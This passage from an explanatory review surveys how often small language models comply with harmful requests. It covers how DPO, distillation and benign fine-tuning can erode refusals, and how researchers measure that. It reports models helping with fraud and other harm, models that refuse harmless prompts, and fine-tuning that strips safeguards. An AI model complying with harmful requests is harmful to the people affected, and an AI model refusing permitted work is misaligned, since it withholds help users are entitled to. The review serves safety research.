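Of the 59 small models, 22 (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions. Two Qwen2 models had the lowest rate of harmful answers, 10%. The models form two clusters, with 27 at 27% or lower, 29 at 41% or higher, and only three in between. Most of the lower cluster comes from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and Tsinghua University's MiniCPM project. The higher cluster includes Hugging Face's SmolLM models, most of Stability AI's StableLM models, H2O's Danube models, and TinyLlama.

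The gap between the clusters is far too wide to be due to chance, but small differences within a cluster could be. For example, Llama-3.2-1B gave only six more harmful answers than Qwen2.5-1.5B, and another set of 70 questions could easily reverse their order.

The 37.3% also depends on which models were on the list. The list includes seven versions of TinyLlama, six of which exceed 50%. Counting TinyLlama once, as version 1.0, would lower the share to 32%. The figure is not weighted by how many people use each model.

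Across all 59 models, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between size and the direct-request rate, and they put more weight on training data and methods. The 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM chat model had four times the rate of the 12-billion-parameter one, but Qwen3-14B, the other large model in the survey, scored 20.0%, only slightly below Qwen3-4B at 22.9%. In the SmolLM family, the rate rose with size, from 48.6% at 135 million parameters to 71.4% at 1.7 billion. A very weak model may fail to understand a request, which can look like caution.

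Newer models weren't reliably safer either. Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 71.4% to 44.3% between SmolLM and SmolLM2, but Alibaba's models got worse. The three Qwen2.5 models, from September 2024, averaged 13%, while three Qwen3 models of similar sizes, from April 2025, averaged 28%. A developer who replaces a small model with its successor can't assume the old safety result still applies.

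### Why an earlier study found lower rates

Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, came to a more reassuring conclusion. They tested 13 small models with direct requests and reported rates generally around or below 10% for the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen families. Three other models did worse. All 13 also appear in the later survey, so it's possible to compare the results model by model:

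| Model | Wang and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.1% | 4.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.0% | 1.4% |
| MiniCPM-1B | 22.9% | 14.5% |
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6% | 7.6% |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B (v1.0 in the survey) | 71.4% | 63.8% |
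| MobileLLaMA-1.4B | 77.1% | 30.8% |
| MobiLlama-1B | 64.3% | 21.0% |

The choice of models accounts for part of the difference between the two studies. Ten of the 13 models that Yi and colleagues tested belong to the four safer families, compared with 23 of the 59 in the survey. The survey's average direct-request rate is about 39% for all 59 models and 30% for these 13. But Yi and colleagues' average for the same 13 was only 13%, and every model had a lower rate in their study. The prompts, the judge or both must explain most of the remaining gap, since the two teams otherwise ran the models in much the same way, using the models' own chat templates with sampling switched off.

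Yi and colleagues averaged the results from five public prompt sets, including XSTest's unsafe prompts and StrongREJECT, which has 313 questions about things that AI usage policies forbid. The choice of prompt set can change a result considerably. MiniCPM-1B gave harmful answers to 5% of the XSTest prompts and 25% of the StrongREJECT ones. The survey's set is also unusual because 25 of its 70 questions concern political lobbying, government decisions, or legal, financial and health advice, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model helps with crime.

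Prompts are probably not the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their direct-request test on five other prompt sets, including StrongREJECT and AdvBench, which Yi and colleagues had also used. The same model families did well or badly as before. This confirms the ranking, but tests that rank models identically can still give quite different rates.

The judges also differed. Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, while the HarmBench classifier checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request. If a model writes an ordinary campaign message aimed at a particular group of voters, which some usage policies forbid, the HarmBench classifier may well count it as a success, but Llama Guard may not flag it as hazardous.

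A third study, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), gives some support to the lower figures. Llama-3.2-3B gave at least partly harmful answers to 4% of 50 direct requests, according to the study's main judge. That is close to Yi and colleagues' 4.7% and far from the survey's 27.1%. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but a 4% result would be very unlikely if the true rate on these prompts were 27%.

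The better-trained families have no single rate of answering harmful requests. Measured rates for Llama-3.2-3B include 4% and 27%, so a developer needs to know which requests and which judge produced a figure. The evidence that TinyLlama often answers harmful requests is much firmer, because its rate exceeded 60% in both studies and 50% on each of Yi and colleagues' five prompt sets.

### Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters

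The survey only covers models up to 5 billion parameters, but many popular open models are slightly larger. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited open models, many of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their benchmarks included both the toxic and the harmless prompts from OR-Bench. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

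| Model | Harmful answers to toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.8% | 0.04% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The rates again vary widely, even though the models are all about the same size. The second column of figures shows that a model can have a low harmful-answer rate without refusing everything that sounds risky. Qwen2.5-7B did well on both measures, while Airavata, a model built for Hindi, did badly on both. Across all the models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates.

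They also had a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge the same answers. The two judges' results had a correlation of 0.99 on refusals of harmless prompts but only 0.36 on harmful compliance. Most of the disagreements involved answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning followed by an answer. When one of the two researchers checked 50 disputed XSTest answers by hand, he agreed with the Llama judge on 47. That is some reason to trust the figures in the table, but models with similar rates could rank differently under another judge.

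Measured rates vary widely for Mistral-7B, Mistral AI's chat model of the same size as Zephyr. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, the main judge rated its answers to 46% of the 50 direct requests as harmful or partly harmful. With a rule-based judge, the figure was 16%, close to the 13.8% on OR-Bench. Partly harmful answers probably account for much of the main judge's higher figure. Over the whole test, which included disguised requests, that judge rated 62% of Mistral-7B's answers as at least partly harmful but only 8.8% as fully harmful. Even so, Mistral-7B's direct-request rate was well above those of Qwen2.5-7B (4%), Llama-3-8B (0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (0%) under the same judge.

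Reasoning models can also give harmful answers at high rates. Yi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. It gave harmful answers to 47% of direct requests, compared with 6% for Llama-3-8B. Yi and colleagues suggest that the imitation training data contained too few safety examples. The high rate of DeepSeek-R1-7B on OR-Bench fits this explanation, since that model comes from the same distillation project.

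### Which kinds of request get through?

Wang and colleagues break their results down by category, but only as averages over all 59 models and all 12 of their test methods. Direct requests are just one of the 12, and the other 11 use adversarial prompts. These are five of the 14 categories:

| Category | Average rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 60% | 51% to 70% |
| Fraud | 50% | 36% to 64% |
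| Malware | 41% | 38% to 44% |
| Legal opinion | 31% | 8% to 55% |
| Health consultation | 18% | 9% to 26% |

Of the 14 categories, illegal activity had the second-highest rate, fraud the sixth-highest and legal opinion the third-lowest. The models therefore seem to have been worse at withholding illegal advice than at avoiding harmful answers to legal questions.

This evidence is weak, however. Each category has only five questions, so one oddly worded question can shift the average a lot. The interval for legal opinion is so wide that it overlaps those for both fraud and illegal activity. The result also fits poorly with SORRY-Bench, on which most models answered legal questions. Wang and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the order of neighbouring categories, but they find statistically significant differences between the extremes, such as government decisions (61%)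 and health consultation (18%).

These averages also can't be read as rates for plain requests. Adversarial prompts may work better for some subjects than for others, so the subjects could rank differently when a user simply asks. Across all subjects, the average for direct requests is 39%, not far below the 44% average across the 12 methods, but the gap could be larger in any one category.

The evidence is better for crime as a whole. Wang and colleagues grouped seven of their categories, including illegal activity, fraud and malware, to match SORRY-Bench's domain of crimes and torts. The models' scores on the 35 questions in these categories correlated strongly (0.94) with their scores on the SORRY-Bench domain. A short test can therefore give a developer a reasonable idea of whether a model is unusually likely to help with crime, even if it can't measure fraud and theft separately.

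The correlation was lower for unqualified advice, at 0.75. That group combined legal, financial and health advice with government decisions, and it contained both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring of the 14 categories. Its average is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles legal questions.

### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these studies are old by the end of 2026. The newest Gemma and Qwen generations in the survey are Gemma 3 and Qwen3, both from spring 2025. Gemma-3-1B had a direct-request rate of 22.9%. The survey doesn't cover later releases such as SmolLM3 or IBM's Granite-4.1-3B. Their predecessors' rates aren't a reliable guide to theirs, since the rate doubled between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

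Developers' own reports do not always include tests on harmful requests. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Mistral AI models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The chat versions went through SFT and then an online form of DPO, in which a reward model ranks two new answers from the model being trained. The paper gives scores for general knowledge, mathematics, code, image understanding and chat quality, but none for harmful requests. The Zephyr paper, published more than two years earlier, also left out this test but included a caveat saying so, which *Ministral 3* does not.

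In an informal outside check, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 refused 23 of 30 plain harmful requests (77%). With so few prompts, the true share of such requests that it doesn't refuse could be from about 12% to 41%. Even 12% would matter to a company planning to offer the model to the public.

Liquid AI's LFM2 models have between 350 million and 8 billion parameters, small enough for phones and laptops. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives results on public benchmarks for knowledge, instruction following, mathematical reasoning and languages, but not for safety. The company also removed examples with refusal patterns or unhelpful answers from its supervised fine-tuning data. Removing needless refusals makes sense, but a filter for refusal patterns will tend to remove justified ones too. Testing the models with harmful requests would show whether later training stages made up for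 that.

*Olmo 3* (2025), an ordinary model report from the Allen Institute for AI, includes safety tests. It gives results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on HarmBench, StrongREJECT, XSTest and several other safety benchmarks after SFT, after DPO and in its final form, so readers can see at which stage safety improved or declined. It also lists results for other small models, such as Qwen3-8B. The institute averages the benchmarks into one safety score, which mixes refusals of harmful requests with social bias, knowledge of dangerous subjects and resistance to adversarial prompts.

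## Does training for helpfulness make a small model answer more harmful requests?

Training for helpfulness sometimes makes a small model answer more harmful requests. The best evidence comes from testing the same model before and after a round of training, but few developers publish such tests. In the available comparisons, harmful answers rose sharply in one small model, rose a little in another and hardly changed in a third. The training data, especially whether it includes refusals, probably explains much of the difference.

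### What happened to refusals in Zephyr

Zephyr's developers deliberately removed some of the caution from its training data when they filtered the UltraChat dialogues for helpfulness. They report in the model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* that removing "the in-built alignment of these datasets" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. They don't give the size of the gain or the number of refusals they removed. The deleted text also included needless disclaimers about personal experiences, so the higher score doesn't prove that refusing harmful requests lowers MT-Bench scores.

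In the published HarmBench results, Zephyr gave harmful answers to 83% of the 200 standard requests when testers asked them plainly (95% interval: 78% to 88%), the highest rate among the 29 language models compared. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Zephyr had narrowly beaten on MT-Bench, gave no harmful answers. Ten of the 15 adversarial methods, which disguise the requests, got harmful answers from Zephyr less often than asking plainly did.

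The base model doesn't explain this result on its own. Mistral AI's own 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had no specific safety training either, gave harmful answers to 46% of the same requests, which is still high but 37 percentage points below Zephyr's rate. The two models differed in both fine-tuning data and training methods, so the gap could come from the filtered dialogues, DPO or both.

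To separate these causes, someone would have to train four versions of Zephyr, with and without the filter and with and without DPO, and give them all the same harmful requests. The HarmBench results cover only the finished model. The only published comparison of Zephyr before and after DPO on harmful requests is a pair of examples in the Zephyr paper's appendix. Both versions wrote the scam text message in the first example. In the second, the user asked the model to "roast" them. The SFT version insulted the user's taste in music and cooking, while the DPO version criticized their creativity and time management fairly politely.

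Tunstall and colleagues concluded from these examples that the DPO version is sometimes more polite and sometimes simply complies. They thought that adding harmful requests to the DPO data would probably make the model safer. Two examples are too few to show whether DPO made Zephyr more compliant overall. However, the scam message shows that the SFT version would already help with at least one kind of fraud, so DPO can't be the whole cause.

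### The same model before and after DPO

The survey of 59 small models by Wang and colleagues includes three models in two versions, one with SFT only and one with DPO added. These are the results for direct requests, with an approximate interval for each change that treats the two sets of 70 answers as independent:

| Model | Harmful answers after SFT | After SFT and DPO | Change (points) | 95% interval |
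|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 13 of 70 (18.6%) | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | +27 | +12 to +42 |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 29 of 70 (41.4%) | 36 of 70 (51.4%) | +10 | −6 to +26 |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 43 of 70 (61.4%) | 42 of 70 (60.0%) | −1 | −18 to +15 |

MiniCPM-2B's rise is much too large to be chance. The interval for H2O-Danube2's rise includes zero, so the rise could be due to which 70 questions happened to be in the test. H2O-Danube-1.8B barely changed, but it already gave harmful answers to most of the questions after SFT, so it had less room to get worse.

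A paired test would be better, because both versions of each model answered the same questions. Such a test ignores the questions on which the two versions behaved alike and looks only at those on which they differed. For H2O-Danube2, suppose the DPO version gave harmful answers to seven questions that the SFT version had handled safely, and no question went the other way. If DPO made no difference, each of those seven changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The probability of all seven going the same way would be:

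$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.016$$

That would be fairly good evidence of a real rise. With eight changes for the worse and one for the better, the probability is 0.04, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine and two, it is 0.065, which is above the threshold. The net change is seven questions in every case, so we can't tell from the published totals whether the result meets the threshold. Wang and colleagues have promised to share their detailed results, so anyone should be able to run this test.

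Wang and colleagues conclude that adding DPO usually raises the rate of harmful answers by 10 to 40 percentage points. They base this on all 12 of their test methods, not only on direct requests. Averaged over the 12, the rate rose in all three pairs, by 19 points for MiniCPM-2B, 7 for H2O-Danube2 and 9 for H2O-Danube-1.8B. For direct requests alone, only one of the three pairs clearly supports the conclusion.

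*Tulu 3* (2024) provides a fourth comparison, using a better-trained model. It reports safety results for the 8-billion-parameter version of the Allen Institute for AI's open model family after each training stage. The model's HarmBench score, the share of harmful requests that it does not fulfil, fell from 98.4% after SFT to 94.4% after DPO. The text part of HarmBench's test split has 320 requests, so the number it fulfilled rose from about 5 to about 18. The difference is 4 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 7. A final stage of reinforcement learning hardly changed the score (94.7%).

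*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a separate training run that started from the same SFT model and used the same preference data. The HarmBench score fell from 98.8% to 95.3%, so the first result is unlikely to be a fluke. The average over all safety benchmarks, some of which use adversarial prompts, fell further, from 93.2 to 87.3.

Over the same stages, Tulu 3's score on XSTest rose from 90.4 to 92.4. XSTest contains more harmless prompts than harmful ones, so a model that becomes more willing to answer everything can gain there while losing on HarmBench. That is probably what happened here, though the two scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. The HarmBench loss was also small compared with the differences between developers' models. Even after DPO, Tulu 3 scored much higher on HarmBench than Llama 3.1 8B (82.8%) or Ministral 8B (53.4%).

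Other models changed less. The 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* chat model's XSTest score rose from 91.3 after SFT to 93.1 after DPO, while the reasoning version's score stayed at 91.6. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested the Swiss model Apertus v1.5 at several stages of training and found that later training did not consistently improve safety. Most of those tests concerned protecting private data, which is a different skill from refusing to help with a crime.

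Rewarding a model for harmlessness doesn't guarantee fewer harmful answers either. Starling 7B is a version of the chat model OpenChat 3.5, trained further by reinforcement learning with a reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness. On HarmBench's standard requests, OpenChat gave harmful answers to 50.5% and Starling to 65%. The gap is larger than chance would explain. However, this comparison is weaker than the ones above because the OpenChat release in that test may not be the one Starling started from.

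### How DPO could weaken refusals

To explain the rise after DPO, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that if the preference pairs mainly reward general helpfulness and include little about safety, widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers may make refusals less likely. They compared finished models whose developers had not fully disclosed the training, and they warn that most such comparisons can't establish a cause.

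The DPO objective shows why the idea is plausible. Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that raises the probability of answer $y$ fastest. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Each step is therefore meant to make the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely and the rejected answer $y_l$ less likely, but only for requests $x$ in the preference data $\mathcal{D}$.

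If the data contain no harmful requests, no term in the formula preserves the model's refusal of them. The reference model limits drift only on the answers in the pairs, so the model can drift on harmful requests without increasing the loss.

Refusals can still change as a side effect, because the same parameters produce all of the model's answers. If the rater usually prefers direct, complete answers and marks down those that open with an apology or a disclaimer, the model may learn to avoid such openings everywhere, including when asked to help with fraud. With other data, the side effect could be small, or the model could even refuse more often, which would fit the mixed results for the three pairs.

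Wang and colleagues also noticed that the DPO versions often began by refusing and then complied. This suggests that the models had retained the tendency to open with a refusal but no longer reliably stopped there. This is consistent with DPO weakening what SFT had taught, but it doesn't show which preference pairs were responsible.

### What the preference pairs need to contain

The obvious remedy is to add pairs in which the request is harmful and the preferred answer is a refusal. This adds a term to the formula that raises the probability of refusing. However, an experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that the effect also depends on the rejected answer.

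The researchers used DPO to train two small chat models solely to refuse harmful requests. But the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals dropped similarly on requests the models had not seen in training. Since the researchers did not try to keep the models helpful, a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

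The problem came from the preference pairs, whose answers the models had generated themselves. Both models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. DPO could then widen the gap in probability between the two refusals while making both less likely. The researchers call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". In a simpler experiment, they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

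An example with invented numbers shows how the loss allows this. Before training, a model has a 45% chance of giving refusal A, a 45% chance of giving refusal B and a 10% chance of complying. The training data rank A above B.

| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (preferred) | 45% | 30% |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 45% | 5% |
| Compliance | 10% | 65% |

Refusal A was as likely as refusal B and is now six times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.61, which counts as an improvement. Yet the model now complies with most requests of this kind. This can happen because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two refusals, not on how the remaining probability is distributed among other responses.

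During DPO, Zephyr also became less likely to give the preferred answers, mostly after the first of the three passes through the data. By the end, its loss on the held-back pairs was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 it would have had without DPO. The team still kept the three-pass model because it scored highest on MT-Bench. The training log doesn't show which answers became more likely instead, so it can't be used to tell whether refusals became rarer.

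DPO can also make a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) is a case study of Hausa, a major West African language, that used preference pairs with a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant answer as the rejected one. After SFT on the smaller of two training sets, the model refused every harmful test prompt but also 40.5% of the harmless ones. Adding DPO cut false refusals to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

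The Hausa pairs taught the model to distinguish refusal from compliance, whereas most pairs in *Unintentional Unalignment* contrasted two refusals. The studies also used different models and languages, so the pairs may not be the only reason for the opposite results. Still, a developer who wants DPO to preserve refusals has good reason to check that the rejected answers to harmful requests are actually harmful.

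### Tulu 2, where the safety score did not fall

The strongest evidence against blaming helpfulness training in general is in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The study applied DPO to Tulu 2, an older model from the Allen Institute for AI, using 14 different preference datasets. Training on UltraFeedback, the dataset used in Zephyr's second round, made the model more helpful with no measured loss of safety. Its score for following instructions rose from 44.2 to 52.8, while its safety score went from 91.8 to 91.9 out of 100.

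Ivison and colleagues trained their model much as Zephyr was trained. They also chose the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one, made three passes through the data and used the same learning rate. But they set $\beta$ to 0.01, a tenth of Zephyr's value, which lets the model drift further from its starting point. If training on UltraFeedback reliably made models stop refusing harmful requests, it should have done so here.

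The models' training before DPO may explain the difference. The Llama 2 base model scored only 32.7 for safety, but SFT raised this to 91.8, so Tulu 2 was already fairly safe when DPO began. Zephyr's SFT used dialogues from which its developers had removed cautious language. SFT is therefore a more likely source of Zephyr's high rate of harmful answers than UltraFeedback. However, the two models also had different base models, and nobody has published a HarmBench result for Zephyr before DPO.

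This result is limited evidence about small models because the main Tulu 2 model had 13 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3, and its safety score fell slightly, from 92.8 to 91.7, after DPO on UltraFeedback.

The other reason is that the safety score is not a compliance rate. It averages two tests. ToxiGen gives the model hateful text about various groups and measures how often it continues with something toxic, which reveals nothing about help with theft or fraud. The other half is the F1 score on XSTest, which combines two questions: how many of the unsafe prompts the model refused, and how many of its refusals were justified. In terms of counts, it is:

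$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe prompts refused, $FP$ is the number of safe prompts refused and $FN$ is the number of unsafe prompts answered. Suppose a model refuses 180 of the 200 unsafe prompts and 30 of the 250 safe ones. Its F1 score is 0.88. After more training, it refuses 165 unsafe prompts and only 5 safe ones. It now answers 35 unsafe prompts instead of 20, but its F1 score rises to 0.89.

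These numbers are invented, and Tulu 2 may not have changed this way. But a steady score is consistent with a moderate rise in harmful answers if false refusals fell at the same time. A fall in false refusals would have been much less likely to offset a rise as large as MiniCPM-2B's.

Ivison and colleagues also trained the 13-billion-parameter model separately on nine subsets of UltraFeedback. Its safety score ranged from 87.5, with prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, to 92.2, with questions based on false premises. Eight of the subsets lowered the score at least slightly, but the full dataset didn't, so its effect may depend on a balance between prompts that weaken caution and prompts that reinforce it.

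### Copying a reasoning model

Training for helpfulness usually means rewarding good answers to everyday requests. Many recent small models have also learned to reason by copying a larger model's worked solutions, mostly to problems unrelated to safety. This distillation can raise the rate of harmful answers too.

DeepSeek made its small distilled models by fine-tuning mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen family on reasoning generated by its large R1 model. Wang and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 27.1% of direct requests and the 7-billion-parameter version to 51.4%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary chat model, had a rate of 12.9%, but the smaller distilled model was not fine-tuned directly from it. The larger distilled model gave harmful answers more often than all but one of the Qwen chat models in the survey.

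The distilled models began nearly all of their reasoning by restating the request as a problem to solve and expressing uncertainty about where to start. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models didn't detect harmful intent, probably because the distillation data contained too little about safety. Yi and colleagues had already proposed the same explanation for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version.

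To check the explanation, Wang and colleagues tested two other models of the same size that had learned from the same family of teachers, but with data that included reasoning about safety. For these they give only averages over all 12 test methods, so the fair comparison is with the first model's average and not with its rate on direct requests:

| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | Average rate of harmful answers over 12 methods |
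|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 28.9% |
| STAR1-R1-Distill | 6.7% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 1.6% |

The differences are large and suggest that the cause is the content of the data rather than distillation itself. A small model can evidently learn from a reasoning teacher and also learn to refuse. But the averages don't show how often the two safer models refuse harmless requests, and a model that refuses nearly everything would also score close to zero. They also don't show how much, if at all, the safety data reduced the models' ability in mathematics.

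### Why better models look safer

Across the whole survey, more helpful or capable models tended to give fewer harmful answers, although the evidence so far might suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by their rates of harmful answers to direct requests. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.71, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Models trained on more text also tended to give fewer harmful answers to direct requests, with a correlation of −0.49.

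Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are harder to fool with simple harmful requests. But a developer with enough money and staff to build a strong model may also have more to spend on safety training, in which case MMLU scores partly reflect the developer's resources. The survey compares finished models that differ in many ways at once, so it can't separate these explanations or show that teaching a model more facts makes it refuse. For some adversarial methods, the correlation between MMLU scores and safety reverses, and the more capable models give more harmful answers.

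The pattern may not hold for milder kinds of illegality either. Otroshi Shahreza gave 12 models fictional news articles, literary texts and program files with their copyright notices. In plain requests, the user asked for help republishing the work as their own, removing the notice, or translating or adapting the work without credit. Swiss law protects such notices, so complying helps the user break the law, though these requests are much less alarming than most in HarmBench. The models complied with 48% to 91% of them.

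The 12 models formed six pairs, each a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and the larger model complied more often in every pair. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 complied 48% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 complied 68% of the time. The smaller Qwen3 model complied 67% of the time and the larger one 87%. Some of the other gaps were only a few points and could be due to chance. Larger models are usually more capable, so greater ability evidently doesn't lead a model to refuse every kind of unlawful request.

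A comparison between models also can't predict what one more round of training will do to a single model. For example, a well-funded developer's model might give harmful answers to 10% of direct requests and a hobbyist's model to 70%. If both developers then added a round of helpfulness training, the rates might rise to 20% and 75%. The stronger model would still be much safer, so a survey would find the same reassuring correlation even though the extra training had made both models worse. In a real case, MiniCPM-2B's rate more than doubled after DPO but was still well below TinyLlama's 71.4%.

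Ivison and colleagues' experiments show a single model's benchmark scores and safety moving apart. Two of their 14 preference datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These are the results for Tulu 2 after DPO on the 2023 votes, with those for UltraFeedback alongside:

| Score (higher is better) | Before DPO | After Chatbot Arena 2023 | After UltraFeedback |
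|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 67.3 | 91.9 |

With the 2024 votes, the safety score fell further, to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. With the 2023 votes, training with PPO lowered the safety score to 79.4, about half the drop seen with DPO. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own new answers.

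Both datasets improved Tulu 2's instruction-following by similar amounts, but only UltraFeedback did so without lowering its safety score. The three versions did not differ on MMLU, so a developer who checked only MMLU and instruction-following would have missed the drop in safety.

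## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals a model already had?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model fulfil harmful requests it used to refuse. Some experiments found a severe effect and others almost none. In this setting, the training described in the previous section has already turned a base model into an assistant that refuses most harmful requests, and another developer then adapts it to a new task with examples that contain nothing harmful.

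Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The team later summarised the study for policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). Fine-tuning on several popular harmless datasets made the models answer significantly more harmful requests, though the increase was smaller than with data designed to weaken the safeguards. The researchers give the example of somebody who customises a model for a school app without realising that this also removes safety measures.

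### A study of 150 checkpoints

Fraser and colleagues tested how consistent this effect is by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two general collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, and Stanford researchers generated Alpaca with an OpenAI model. Fraser and colleagues used versions without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 examples.

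They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that most of the studies in this section also use. LoRA freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. For a table of parameters $W$, the adapted version is:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are two thin tables of width $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048 and $r$ is 16, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

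Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of two models on each of two datasets, repeating every run with five random seeds and saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a follow-up experiment added 50. They tested all 150 on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests.

The compliance rate rose substantially for both models on both datasets. Later passes either raised it further or left it at the higher level. The spread between seeds mentioned earlier, from 73% to 82%, was for Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly, where one copy of the model fulfilled about 40 more requests than another.

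Part of this spread comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Even a single checkpoint gave different rates across five runs of the benchmark, and the rates varied more after fine-tuning than before. One checkpoint's response to a request for something cruel about Asian students was a rebuke in one run and the cruel text itself in another.

In the follow-up, Fraser and colleagues tested whether the data or the training process itself caused the rise in compliance. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. Compliance ended only slightly above its starting level, and was below that level after one pass through the Dolly questions. They concluded that the damage comes mainly from answers whose content or format is new to the model.

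### Did the starting models refuse to begin with?

This study is hard to read as evidence about lost refusals because it is unclear which models it started from. Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, which would mean they had already learned to act as assistants. But the paper links to the download pages of the base models. The chat versions have separate pages, with "Instruct" in their names. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

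A base model can look cautious when it is only unhelpful. If asked for a threatening letter, it may just ramble, and the SORRY-Bench judge counts an answer without useful content as a refusal. If fine-tuning on Dolly then teaches the model to answer questions, its compliance rate will rise even though it had few real refusals to begin with.

The follow-up has the same ambiguity, because training a model on its own answers would keep its compliance rate low whether it started as a base model or a chat model. A base model's answers would include a lot of rambling, so it wouldn't learn to answer properly, while a chat model's answers would keep it close to its existing behaviour. The study is therefore good evidence that results vary between training runs, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data removes refusals.

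Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* by naming the chat versions they used. They generated 1,000 harmless examples in the style of Dolly, checked them by hand for anything related to safety, and translated them into eight languages. They then fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for one pass over the data, using three random seeds per language.

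For three of the models they also compared a weaker LoRA correction ($\alpha/r = 2$) with the stronger one in their main experiments ($\alpha/r = 8$). These are the compliance rates on SORRY-Bench in English:

| Model | Before | English data, weaker | English data, stronger | Hindi data, weaker | Hindi data, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
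| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
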